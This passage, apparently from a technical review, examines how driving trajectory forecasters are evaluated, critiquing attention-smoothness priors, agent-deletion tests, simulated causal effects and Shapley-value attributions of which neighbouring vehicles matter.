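4. Throughout, the other 20 cars drive straight ahead at constant speed in the two outer lanes.

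In the "major" version, the car in the left lane starts behind and has to wait. In the mirror-image "minor" version, it starts in front and the car in the right lane has to wait. Cao and colleagues collected 50 training trajectories of the major version but only 15 or 40 of the minor one (30% or 80% as many). They set aside a fifth of the total for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Cao, Biyik and colleagues' project page, *Leveraging Smoothness Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, also lists ratios of 10% and 60%.

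The imbalance mimics the rarity of some events on real roads. A network could learn from the major case that the car in the left lane waits, but this rule is wrong in every minor case, where the network has to detect which car is in front.

The braking scene, Halting Car, also has 22 cars and two versions. In "Stop", the leader halts suddenly and then accelerates again. In "Go", the leader and follower both keep a constant speed. Cao and colleagues trained once with 50 Stop and 15 Go trajectories and once with the numbers reversed. The Go version is useful because a network trained mostly on stops might predict braking even when the leader's steady speed is evidence against it.

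For each version of each scene they tested the forecaster on 50 new trajectories, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times.

In each scene, only one of the 22 cars ever reacts to another (the rear car in Double Merge and the follower in Halting Car). If a network spreads its attention equally over the other 21 cars, each gets a weight of 1/21, or about 0.048, so more than 95% of the attention goes to cars that have no influence.

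### The network and its smoothness penalty

Cao and colleagues kept the overall design of Social Attention. At every time step, their forecaster does the following for each car $i$:

1. For every other car $j$, it combines the states of both cars into a vector $o_{ij}^t$. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, keeps this vector up to date. A similar vector, $o_{ii}^t$, summarises car $i$'s own motion.
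2. It passes these vectors through a learned function $F$ and takes the dot product of car $i$'s own vector with each pair's vector. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights:

$$\theta_{ij}^t = \frac{\exp\langle F(o_{ii}^t),\, F(o_{ij}^t)\rangle}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\langle F(o_{ii}^t),\, F(o_{ik}^t)\rangle}\, .$$

3. It adds up the pair vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Another recurrent network uses the sum, together with car $i$'s own motion, to predict the next position and how uncertain it is.

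These weights are easier to interpret than those of PlanT 2.0, because the vector for a pair of cars contains nothing about any third car. But the vector does include the state of car $i$, here the ego vehicle, so a high weight on an outer-lane car could be useful to the network even if that car's movements are not.

The new element is a penalty that the network pays during training whenever its attention changes:

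$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\theta_{ij}^t-\theta_{ij}^{t-1}\right)^2}\, .$$

For each of the $N$ cars, this measure adds up how far the list of attention weights moves at each step, over all $T$ steps. Mathematicians call this total variation, and engineers have long used it to remove noise from images. If all the weight moves from one car to another in a single step, one entry falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt2$, or 1.41. If the same switch takes 20 equal steps, each step adds $\sqrt2/20$ and the total is again 1.41.

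The table gives the penalty for one car's attention over 100 time steps.

| Attention over 100 steps | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Equal weight on all 21 other cars | 0 |
| All weight on the car that matters | 0 |
| All weight on one outer-lane car | 0 |
| One complete switch in a single step | 1.41 |
| One complete switch over 20 equal steps | 1.41 |
| From equal weights to one car and back again | 1.95 |
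| A shift of 0.05 back and forth between two cars at every step | 7.00 |

A barely visible flicker costs as much as five complete switches. The penalty therefore mainly discourages flicker and hardly interferes with a single well-timed change. It also does not quite match the way Cao and colleagues describe it. They say that attention should not change rapidly, but the penalty is the same for a rapid switch as for a slow one. It fits their other description better, that attention should not change frequently. (Squaring the distances would have penalised speed. The sudden switch would then cost 2 and the gradual one 0.1.)

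The first three rows matter more for judging whether the network attends to the right vehicles. The penalty is zero for perfect attention, but also for attention that stays on the wrong car from beginning to end. Because the penalty contains no information about which car matters, the network has to learn that from its prediction errors. Cao and colleagues object that a rival approach, the sparsity prior, encourages a network to attend to only a few agents, which may be the wrong ones, but smooth attention may also be on the wrong agents.

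Smoothing could still help indirectly. With only 65 training trajectories, some outer-lane car's position will by chance help prediction at a given moment, and a network whose attention can jump freely between cars can exploit one such coincidence after another. If jumps are penalized, the network does better by attending to a car that is useful throughout the trajectory, and coincidences rarely last that long. This would also explain why the penalty should matter most when data are scarce.

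Cao and colleagues support their claim that people attend smoothly with research showing that deliberate shifts of attention are slower than involuntary ones. They assume that attention in driving is mostly deliberate. Their evidence that social attention changes slowly is a study of infants, which is rather distant from driving. One of their own examples suggests that drivers also shift attention quickly. In it, a driver slows down after seeing an aggressive overtaking manoeuvre in the rear-view mirror, which requires a quick glance away from the road ahead. They also argue that the set of relevant vehicles in traffic seldom changes abruptly, an argument that does not depend on the human evidence.

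### How much the prediction errors fell

Besides smoothing, Cao and colleagues added a "sequence loss". Social Attention learns to predict one step at a time, always from the true positions up to that point. In use, it has to continue from its own predictions, so small errors add up. A bias of 5 centimetres per step becomes 3 metres after 60 steps. With the sequence loss, the network also predicts the whole future path during training, continuing from its own output, and the loss includes the errors along the way.

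They compared several versions:

| Version | Attention weights | Sequence loss | Smoothness penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Attention | Learned | No | No |
| Without smoothing | Learned | Yes | No |
| Equal attention | 1/21 for each car | Yes | Not needed |
| "Correct" attention | Set by hand | Yes | Not needed |
| Full method | Learned | Yes | Yes |

In the version with "correct" attention, each of the two main cars gives all its attention to the other for the whole scene.

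The full method had lower ADE and FDE than Social Attention in both scenes, in both major and minor cases and at every ratio of major to minor cases ($p<0.01$ throughout). In Double Merge, it also had lower errors than the versions with equal attention and without smoothing, and did about as well as the version with "correct" attention. Halting Car showed a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues give the errors only as bar charts, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

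The $p$-values show that the sequence loss and the smoothness penalty together improved on Social Attention, but not how much of the gain came from smoothing. That would require comparing the full method with the version without smoothing, and Cao and colleagues do not report a significance test for that comparison. The $p$-values presumably reflect variation among the ten training runs. If so, they indicate that the result would survive retraining on the same scripts, but not that it would hold in other kinds of traffic.

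The best evidence for smoothing comes from a test with different amounts of data. Cao and colleagues trained on 3 minor and 10 major trajectories, on 15 and 30, and on 30 and 100. The gap between the full method and the version without smoothing was larger with 13 trajectories than with 130. This is what one would expect if smoothing prevents the network from relying on coincidences, because coincidences are more common in small samples. (The middle setting is slightly odd. Cao and colleagues say they kept the minor case at 30% of the major case, but 15 is half of 30. They may have meant 15 and 50, the numbers in the main experiment.)

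They also tested the method on INTERACTION, which contains about 1,000 minutes of recorded driving at merges, intersections and roundabouts in 12 locations. The full method again had the lowest errors in all three settings. The marks on the charts go up to 0.4 for ADE and 0.6 for FDE, presumably in metres, so there was little error left to remove. This result makes it less likely that smoothing helps only in scripted scenes. The result can't confirm that the network attended to the right vehicles, because there was no version with "correct" attention for comparison.

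### Whether attention was on the right car

Cao and colleagues concluded that smoothing makes attention more accurate. They based this on the full method's errors, which were about as low as those of the version with "correct" attention, and on plots of the weights, which looked better than those of Social Attention.

Similar errors are weak evidence of similar attention. The network learns the pair vectors as well as the weights, so it can compensate for a low weight by learning a longer vector. Half the weight on a vector twice as long contributes the same amount. A network with equal attention could therefore rely almost entirely on the right car by learning near-zero vectors for outer-lane cars. The network with equal attention had higher errors, though, so the compensation was evidently incomplete and the weights affected accuracy.

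The plots show more directly how much attention each main car gives the other at each step, in a major and a minor case of Double Merge. Shading marks the period when the rear car is close to the centre line and has to wait. The full method gives the other main car more weight than Social Attention does, and the weight changes clearly around the merge.

But these are only examples. Cao and colleagues had 50 test trajectories for each case and ten trained networks, but they didn't report the average weight on the other main car across all of them, so a reader can't tell whether the plotted trajectories are typical. The plots also leave out the version without smoothing, so the improvement might come from the sequence loss alone. This is quite plausible, because a network that predicts only one step ahead can rely almost entirely on a car's own current speed. To predict when a waiting car will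 start to move several seconds from now, the network has to use the car it is waiting for.

The definition of correct attention also has a problem. The rear car waits for the front car, so it should attend to the front car. But the front car changes lanes regardless of what the rear car does. Deleting the rear car would not alter the front car's path, so the rear car's causal effect on it is zero. Cao and colleagues nevertheless count the front car's attention to the rear car as correct. This would be reasonable in a real lane change, since a careful driver checks for a car behind, but their scripted driver does not.

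No attention weights are correct for the front car, because it reacts to nobody and the weights have to add up to one. The network has to put the weight somewhere and then ignore the result. Half of the plotted attention is therefore scored against an answer that contradicts the script. The same is true of the leader in Halting Car if the two cars there are also supposed to attend to each other.

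Even for the rear car, the standard is inconsistent about when attention should be high. The "correct" attention is constant, but the shading in the plots marks a limited period when it should be high. A network whose attention rises and then falls would match the shading but not the constant standard. Cao and colleagues treat the clear change in their network's attention as a success, so they seem to have judged the plots by the shading.

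The scenes also make it easy to find the right car. The irrelevant cars are always in the outer lanes and always move at constant speed, so a network can learn to attend to the other car in the inner lanes without learning who gives way to whom. The right car also never changes during a scene, which suits a method that discourages changes in attention. A better test of the smoothness penalty would have a third car cut in between the leader and the follower, so that the follower's attention has to switch quickly. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, but the penalty probably would not prevent the switch, because they gave it a weight of 0.01, and one complete switch would add only about 0.014 to the loss for each prediction pass.

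The experiments support the claim that the full method predicts these scenes better than Social Attention. They provide much weaker evidence that smoothing moved the attention to the right car. The set-up remains useful because the script determines which car is the right one, so anyone can use it to score attention weights, including on the points that the original scoring got wrong.

### Later attention priors

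#### Smoothing on its own

The follow-up study *Smooth-Trajectron++* (Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov, 2023) tested smoothing without the sequence loss by adding the same kind of penalty to the forecaster Trajectron++. On nuScenes, the final displacement error of four-second vehicle forecasts fell from 3.87 metres to 3.50, about 10%.

There are two reasons to be careful with this number. First, the 3.87 metres comes from Westerhout and colleagues' own attempt to reproduce Trajectron++, whose developers had reported 2.20 metres, and the unexplained difference is more than four times the gain from smoothing. Second, the strength of the penalty made surprisingly little difference. The error stayed between 3.50 and 3.56 metres across five settings, the strongest a thousand times the weakest. If smoother attention were responsible for the gain, the amount of smoothing would probably matter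 more.

The benefit of smoothing here is also puzzling, because Makansi and colleagues found that Trajectron++ predicted nuScenes trajectories equally well without any neighbours. The penalty may reduce the noise that neighbours add without making the network any better at using them.

On highD, a set of recordings of German highways, Westerhout and colleagues found that smoothing attention did not consistently improve predictions of lane changes. They suggest this is because Trajectron++ divides its attention among types of road user, such as cars and pedestrians, and not among individual vehicles. When nearly everyone drives a car, there is little attention to smooth. Because the attention does not distinguish individual vehicles, neither result is evidence about whether smoothing helps a network find the right one.

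#### Attention limited to a few agents

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) developed the sparsity idea instead in *Curb Your Attention*. Part of their forecaster, CRiTIC, estimates which agents influence which others, and training penalises it for predicting too many links. The attention layer then multiplies each weight by the strength of the corresponding link. During training, the layer also replaces information from unlinked agents with random noise, so attending to them doesn't improve the network's forecasts.

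They checked the links against the human labels that Roelofs and colleagues collected for Waymo's recordings. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every labelled agent ranks above every unlabelled one. CRiTIC scored 0.373, while a random ranking would score roughly 0.13, because about 13% of the agents in a scene are labelled. The links are therefore better than chance at identifying the agents people consider important, but they are far from reliable.

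This is a stronger test of attention than a few plots because it gives a number for a whole dataset, although the labels are subjective. Ahmadi and colleagues also removed the agents that people had labelled as irrelevant and measured how much the prediction error changed. They warn that a forecaster could pass this test perfectly by ignoring all other agents.

#### Attention guided by a rule

A network can't learn which vehicle matters from smoothness or sparsity. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) used a rule to provide that information. They were dissatisfied with the attention of HPTR, a leading forecaster, which in one recorded scene gave a high weight to an agent far behind the ego vehicle and hardly any to the agent directly in front.

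Their rule surrounds every agent with an egg-shaped zone that stretches in its direction of travel and is strongest close to the agent. A neighbour's importance to the ego vehicle has two parts:

- how strong the ego vehicle's zone is at the neighbour's position
- how much the neighbour's zone at the ego vehicle's position will strengthen over the next second if both keep their present velocity.

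The second part assigns high importance to a car closing in quickly from behind and little to a parked car that the ego vehicle has already passed. A softmax then turns the scores into shares, as it does for attention weights.

Baden and colleagues tried two ways of combining these shares with the network's learned attention. Suppose the network gives two neighbours weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The simpler method multiplies the two sets and rescales the result, which gives 0.14 and 0.86. If the rule gives a neighbour a share near zero, the network can't raise it. The more flexible method takes a weighted average, and the network learns how much each set counts. If both count equally, the result is 0.35 and 0.65. An extra training loss keeps the combined weights close to the rule's, since the network might otherwise learn to ignore the rule.

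Baden and colleagues tested this on Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 recorded city scenes. They could not check the attention against known interactions, so they asked whether predictions were worse when the attention differed more from the rule. The correlation between this difference and the prediction error was 0.13 without the rule in training and 0.23 with the flexible method. They see the increase as progress, because a large difference could then be a sign that a prediction is likely to be wrong.

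A large difference between a model's attention and the rule would be only a weak warning sign of prediction error, because a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in error. In the final model, which also restricts predictions to physically possible movements, the correlation was only 0.12, about the same as for the network that had never used the rule. Busy scenes might produce both larger errors and larger differences from the rule, in which case the correlation would provide little evidence about attention.

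The rule also did not make predictions more accurate overall. In a comparison without the physical restrictions, min-ADE was 0.82 metres with and without the rule. For vehicles alone, it was slightly higher with the rule, at 1.00 metres compared with 0.96. The rule could still have improved attention, because displacement error can be almost unaffected by which vehicles a model uses. But the case for the rule then depends on its agreement with human intuition.

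Scripted traffic would allow a more direct test of such a rule. In Double Merge, the rear car waits for a car in the next lane because of where both intend to go, but the rule uses only positions and velocities. Before either car begins to turn, the rule might give a similar share of attention to an outer-lane car at a similar distance and speed, although that car has no influence on the rear car. A network trained to follow the rule would then learn the same mistake, and its attention would still look reasonable to someone who didn't know the script.

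## Removing vehicles to measure their effect on drivers and forecasts

A tester can also check a forecaster without looking at its attention. The tester deletes an agent and compares the change in the forecast with the agent's causal effect, which is how much the deletion shifts the ego vehicle's true trajectory. The first large deletion test used recorded traffic, where nobody can measure that effect, and relied on people to judge which agents had no effect.

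### Deleting agents from recorded traffic

Roelofs and colleagues call an agent non-causal if deleting it would leave the ego vehicle's true trajectory unchanged. The recorded trajectory remains correct after the deletion, so a good forecast should not change. Researchers can therefore test forecasts without a recording of the same scene with the agent absent, as long as someone can reliably identify the non-causal agents.

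The labellers marked the causal agents and were told to include any they were unsure about, because removing a causal agent by mistake may make the recorded trajectory incorrect, while a non-causal agent marked by mistake just stays in the scene. The marked agents were on average 28.4 metres from the car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted different groups of agents and measured how much the forecasters' min-ADE changed in each scene, ignoring whether it rose or fell:

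$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{minADE}_k^{\text{deleted}} - \text{minADE}_k^{\text{original}}\right| .$$

Suppose removing vehicles lowers the forecast error from 0.5 to 0.4 metres in one scene and raises it from 0.3 to 0.4 metres in another. The average error stays at 0.4 metres even though both forecasts changed, while the average absolute change in error is 0.1 metres.

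The table shows results for three forecasters trained to predict Waymo's own car. The last three columns give the average change as a percentage of the original error.

| Forecaster | Original min-ADE | All causal agents deleted | All non-causal agents deleted | Equal number of non-causal agents deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 40.6% | 37.5% | 16.4% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 27.1% | 26.8% | 9.3% |
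| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 31.1% | 25.7% | 10.6% |

Deleting all the supposedly irrelevant agents changed the error almost as much as deleting all the relevant ones. The average error rose by only 3 to 6%, so a conventional test would not have shown most of the change.

But there are far more non-causal agents than causal ones. The last column therefore shows the effect of deleting only as many non-causal agents as the scene has causal ones. Deleting the causal agents had two and a half to three times that effect, so the forecasters did distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

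Some of the changed forecasts were plainly wrong. With the non-causal agents removed, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. A version that had trained for too long predicted the car would slow down, even though the road was now emptier.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. The forecasters may have memorised coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They may also have been trained on few nearly empty scenes, or have used other vehicles to work out where the road goes, despite having a map. In these last two cases, the forecaster may perform poorly because the scene is unfamiliar, and not necessarily because it is responding to any particular wrong vehicle.

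A version of MultiPath++ that predicted all agents became somewhat less sensitive to non-causal deletions as its training data grew. The deletions changed its error by 37.0% when it was trained on a tenth of the data and by 25.1% when it was trained on all of it. Randomly dropping stationary agents during training reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also made the forecasts more accurate.

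The results of removing causal agents are harder to interpret, because a good forecast should then move away from the recorded trajectory. Yet MultiPath++'s error fell in 42.7% of scenes, possibly because a forecaster can still match the recording by predicting that an ego vehicle already braking will continue to brake.

Newer forecasters distinguish causal from non-causal agents much more clearly. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels to test two forecasters, MTR and EDA. Deleting causal agents changed their errors by 61.7% and 72.7%, while deleting non-causal agents changed them by 12.7% and 17.0%, so the causal agents had between four and five times the effect. These percentages are only roughly comparable with the 2022 results because the models and their training differ.

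### Two objections to the deletion test

Rahimi and colleagues object that people are bad at recognising indirect effects, such as the effect of the front car in a queue. Roelofs and colleagues' labellers did not have to mark such cars. If a forecasting model correctly takes one into account, its forecast will change when the car is removed, and the test will treat the change as a fault.

They also object to deleting all the non-causal agents at once. Suppose a row of cars in the next lane prevents the ego vehicle from overtaking. Deleting any one of them leaves a gap too short to use, so each is non-causal on its own. Deleting the whole row clears the lane, and a real driver might then overtake. In that case, the recorded trajectory would be the wrong answer for the edited scene even if every label were right.

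### Measuring effects in a simulated crowd

To measure causal effects without human labels, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds with ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), a method in which each agent chooses a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming its neighbours also adjust theirs. The agents are pedestrians crossing an open area, not cars. Their simulations have no random variation, so runs with and without an agent are directly comparable.

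An ordinary ORCA agent knows about everyone nearby. Here, each agent could see only neighbours who were close and within a 210-degree field of view. This restriction let the simulator record who could directly influence whom. Together with the reruns, it gave three classes:

- Removing a non-causal agent shifts the ego agent's trajectory by less than 0.02 (the distances are presumably in metres).
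- Removing a direct causal agent shifts it by more than 0.1, and the ego agent could see this agent.
- Removing an indirect causal agent also shifts it by more than 0.1, but the ego agent could not see this one. The influence passed through somebody else.

Rahimi and colleagues made 20,000 scenes for training and 2,000 for testing. Scenes had 13 agents on average, including 8.35 direct causal, 0.48 indirect causal and 1.31 non-causal ones. Most of the rest presumably fell between the two thresholds. The researchers had to instruct certain agents to walk behind others to get even this many indirect and non-causal agents.

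#### Average Causal Error

The Average Causal Error (ACE) compares each agent's relevance to the forecaster with its true effect $\mathcal{E}_i$. For $K$ agents, with $\hat y_{\varnothing}$ as the forecast for the full scene and $\hat y_i$ as the forecast without agent $i$, it is

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\,\lVert \hat y_{\varnothing}-\hat y_i\rVert - \mathcal{E}_i\Big| .$$

Suppose three agents have true effects of 0, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, and removing them shifts the forecast by 0.03, 0.3 and 0.5 metres. The errors are 0.03, 0.5 and 0.7 metres, so their average, the ACE, is 0.41 metres. The forecaster is nearly right about the non-causal agent but badly underestimates the other two. Reporting the classes separately shows this difference, with an average error of 0.03 metres for the non-causal agent and 0.6 metres for the causal ones.

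The measure compares only the sizes of the shifts. If removing a neighbour shifts the ego agent's true path 0.8 metres to the left and its forecast path 0.8 metres to the right, the error is zero.

Rahimi and colleagues tested six forecasters, including Trajectron++ and AutoBots, a transformer-based model. Each observed eight time steps and predicted the next twelve. The rows are ordered from the most to the least accurate forecaster.

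| ADE | ACE, non-causal agents | ACE, direct causal agents | ACE, indirect causal agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.237 | 0.031 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |
| 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
| 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |

Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasting models already handle irrelevant agents fairly well, and that the bigger problem is underestimating the effects of relevant ones. Most of AutoBots' plotted estimates lie below the true effects, which supports the second point.

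A forecaster that ignored its neighbours would do very well here, as it would in Ahmadi and colleagues' deletion test. Its error on non-causal agents would be below 0.02 by definition, lower than that of all six models. Low errors on non-causal agents therefore don't show that a model can tell relevant agents from irrelevant ones. On causal agents, the same forecaster's error would equal the average true effect, which would be a useful baseline for the other two columns.

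The most accurate forecaster had the largest errors on causal agents. This is possible because ADE is measured only on the full scene, where a forecaster can score well by extending the ego agent's past motion, even if its predictions hardly change when a neighbour is removed. The forecaster in the third row had by far the best causal estimates but only middling accuracy.

Rahimi and colleagues also say that forecasters particularly underestimate indirect effects. The table supports this only modestly. Errors on indirect agents are higher in every row, but the difference is at most 0.09, and for the most accurate forecaster it is 0.001. If indirect effects are smaller than direct ones, the same error is proportionally larger, so the comparison also depends on the average true effect in each class.

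The results conflict less with those of Roelofs and colleagues than they first appear to. Removing one non-causal pedestrian from the simulated crowd shifted the forecasts by a few centimetres, while removing every non-causal agent from a Waymo scene changed the error of the three forecasters in the earlier table by 7 to 14 centimetres. Many small unnecessary reactions could add up to a noticeable change.

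#### What carries over to cars

The method carries over directly, because any traffic simulator that can repeat a scene exactly can supply the true effects needed to calculate an ACE, but the numerical results probably don't carry over.

In the simulated crowd, nearly two thirds of the agents were direct causes and a tenth were non-causal. In the Waymo recordings, labellers marked 13% of agents as causal. A forecaster therefore has many more chances to rely on an irrelevant vehicle in traffic than on an irrelevant pedestrian in the simulation, so good results on the simulation's non-causal agents may not carry over to real traffic.

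Indirect effects are also likely to be more common on roads, where they can pass down a queue of cars. But this takes time, and the effects may not arrive within the few seconds a forecast covers. The tester would then correctly measure zero effect over that period for a car whose braking matters a little later.

The limited field of view matters less for cars following a leader than for cars changing lanes. A driver about to change lanes should check for a vehicle approaching from behind, but the simulated pedestrians never react to anyone behind them. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may also make the pedestrians move unnaturally, since ORCA works best when everyone can see everyone else. They suggest trying more advanced simulators, such as CausalCity.

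### Training forecasters on simulated effects

Simulated effects can also be used to train forecasters. Rahimi and colleagues added a second training task for the forecaster's encoder, which turns a scene into an internal representation. Each version of the task compares the representation of the full scene with those of copies that each have one agent removed.

The contrastive version requires only a label for whether each agent is causal. It pulls the representation of a scene towards that of the full scene if the removed agent is non-causal, and pushes it away if the removed agent is causal.

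The ranking version also uses the size of the effects. For two agents with true effects $\mathcal{E}_i < \mathcal{E}_j$, let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the distances by which removing them moves the representation. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = \max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m),$$

where $m$ is a small margin, here 0.001. Suppose removing the less important agent moves the representation by 0.10 and removing the more important one moves it by 0.04. The loss is 0.061, and training will push the distances towards the right order. If they were the other way round, the loss would be zero. The task teaches the encoder which agent matters more, but not by how many metres the forecast should move.

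Rahimi and colleagues fine-tuned AutoBots with each version and compared the results with plain AutoBots and with Roelofs and colleagues' remedy of randomly dropping non-causal agents during training. Both versions reduced the causal error relative to plain AutoBots. Ranking reduced it most for small, medium and large effects.

Rahimi and colleagues also tested the forecaster on two kinds of scene it had not seen in training. One averaged about 30 people instead of 13, and the other had about 21 people walking from one end of a narrow street to the other. The ranking version generally had the lowest prediction error in both. The order of the methods was much the same for causal error as for prediction error in these unfamiliar scenes, which the researchers take as evidence that the two are linked. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from four ways of training one model in one simulator.

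#### From simulated to real crowds

Nobody knows the true causal effects in a real crowd, so Rahimi and colleagues trained AutoBots on two tasks at once. It learned to predict real trajectories and to rank the importance of simulated agents. The total loss was

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}}^{\text{real}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{causal}}^{\text{simulated}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the causal task. The table gives the ADE in metres on ETH-UCY, a standard collection of five sets of pedestrian recordings, for different amounts of real training data.

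| Training | 25% of real data | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real trajectories only | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Real and simulated trajectories | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| The same, with non-causal agents dropped at random | 0.539 | 0.523 | 0.508 |
| Contrastive task | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
| Ranking task | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

AutoBots trained with the ranking task on a quarter of the real data was as accurate as ordinary AutoBots trained on all of it. The improvement was 4 to 5% at each amount of data. On recordings of basketball players, the ranking task lowered the ADE from 0.562 to 0.544 metres, while simply adding simulated trajectories raised it to 0.567.

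ORCA itself forecast the movement of the ETH-UCY pedestrians with an ADE of 1.28 metres, more than twice that of AutoBots, so the gain did not come from realistic simulated movement. Rahimi and colleagues think that some causal patterns, such as avoiding collisions, are similar in simulated and real crowds even when speeds and turns are not.

But the forecaster may not have become better at recognising who matters in the real crowds. The test measured only displacement error, and Makansi and colleagues had found that neighbours hardly affect it on ETH-UCY. When they retrained Trajectron++ on that dataset without any neighbours, the min-ADE stayed at 0.30 metres. Recognising which neighbours matter should therefore do little to reduce the error, unless AutoBots uses neighbours in ways that Trajectron++ could not.

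Another explanation is that the ranking task generally helps prevent overfitting. Training on the same simulated scenes, but with the causal effects shuffled among the agents, would test this. If accuracy improved just as much, knowing which agents have causal effects would not explain the improvement.

### When two cars block the same lane

Removing one vehicle at a time can miss an effect even when the simulator and the measurements are perfect. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards two stopped cars, one 40 metres ahead and the other 7 metres beyond it. The driver brakes evenly to stop 2 metres behind the first car in the way, and otherwise keeps a constant speed.

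| Cars in the lane | Distance the ego vehicle travels in 6 seconds | Shift from the full scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 38 m | – |
| Farther car only | 45 m | 7 m |
| Nearer car only | 38 m | 0 m |
| Neither | 90 m | 52 m |

Removing one car at a time gives effects of 7 metres and 0 metres, but together the two cars hold the driver back by 52 metres. A forecaster could match both single removals exactly and still predict that the driver would brake on an empty road, because each removal leaves the other car in place.

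Roelofs and colleagues give a similar example, in which two pedestrians block a car's path and removing either one alone makes no difference. This is partly why they used human labels instead of deleting agents and comparing plans. Rahimi and colleagues, however, measure effects by removing one agent at a time. They acknowledge this limitation and leave the effects of groups to future work.

Philosophers have long discussed the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees this and holds back. The first assassin caused the death, even though the dictator would have died without her because the second would have fired instead. The philosopher David Lewis called this preemption. He counted the first assassin as a cause because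 a chain of events, each dependent on the one before, links her to the death, while no such chain links the second assassin to it.

The nearer car is like the first assassin, because the driver brakes for it but would brake for the farther car if the nearer one were absent. The two pedestrians are more like assassins who fire at the same moment, which Lewis called symmetrical overdetermination. He thought people had no clear judgements about such cases, so there may be no agreed answer to which pedestrian the driver is reacting to, and a test that requires a single answer would be arbitrary.

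A simulator can remove vehicles in groups, but most scenes have too many possible groups to test them all. With 21 other cars, as in Double Merge, there are 210 pairs and more than two million groups of any size. The tester has to choose which groups to try or find a way to summarise a sample of them.

### Averaging over groups with Shapley values

Shapley values are one such summary. Lloyd Shapley devised them in cooperative game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

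In the lane example, the "winnings" are the distance by which the cars hold the driver back. The nearer car alone holds the driver back by 52 metres, the farther car alone by 45 metres, and both together by 52 metres.

| Order of arrival | Nearer car adds | Farther car adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer car first | 52 m | 0 m |
| Farther car first | 7 m | 45 m |
| Average (Shapley value) | 29.5 m | 22.5 m |

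The two values add up to the full 52 metres, so the joint effect no longer disappears. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ agents, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the outcome when only the agents in group $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ arrive before $i$.

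Shapley values can give credit to a vehicle that the driver has not reacted to, such as the farther car, which receives 22.5 metres. The second assassin in the story would likewise get a large share of the blame. A Shapley value measures how much a vehicle matters across many versions of the scene, in most of which other vehicles are missing. This makes it useful for finding vehicles that a planner cannot safely overlook, but less useful for deciding where the planner should direct its attention at a given moment.

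#### What the values show about forecasters

Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each neighbour improves a forecast. Their $v(S)$ was the forecaster's error when it received only the neighbours in $S$, so they did not need to know how the real agents would have moved. They summarised a dataset by averaging the Shapley value of each scene's most helpful neighbour.

The neighbours' contribution to the forecasts was close to zero on two pedestrian datasets and on nuScenes. Random agents inserted from other scenes or other moments contributed about as much as the real neighbours. On basketball data, the real players contributed much more than random ones.

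Makansi and colleagues built a stronger version of Trajectron++ with a separate connection for each neighbour. Removing the neighbours still left its min-ADE on nuScenes unchanged at 0.26 metres, but raised it on basketball from 4.78 to 7.49.

They warn that a small value does not show that an agent has no influence, because the forecaster may not have learned to account for it. If the influence is already known to exist, however, a value near zero reveals a failure of the forecaster. Scripted scenes provide that knowledge, which recordings rarely do. In Halting Car, for instance, if the leader had a value near zero, the forecaster would have missed the only interaction in the scene, unless it could infer the follower's reaction from the follower's own past.

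#### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Later forecasters do use neighbouring agents, but this sometimes makes their forecasts worse. Jost and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each agent, and call those that improved a forecast Super Agents and those that made it worse Confounding Agents. They based the values on negative log-likelihood, which is low when the forecaster gives the true trajectory a high probability. The table shows the resulting min-ADE in metres for one forecaster on nuScenes and two on Waymo recordings.

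| Forecaster | All neighbours | Helpful neighbours only | No neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |

Including neighbours in the input improved QEANet's forecasts by only 0.063 metres, but including only the helpful ones would have improved them by 0.155 metres. Jost and colleagues conclude that the harmful neighbours cancel out much of the benefit. MTR and EDA benefited far more from their neighbours, and removing the harmful ones would have improved their forecasts little.

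The middle column probably exaggerates the harm. Jost and colleagues decided which neighbours were helpful using the true future trajectory, which a forecaster would not have, and then measured the error against the same trajectory. Even if every neighbour moved the forecast at random, some would happen to move it in the right direction, and keeping only those would reduce the error.

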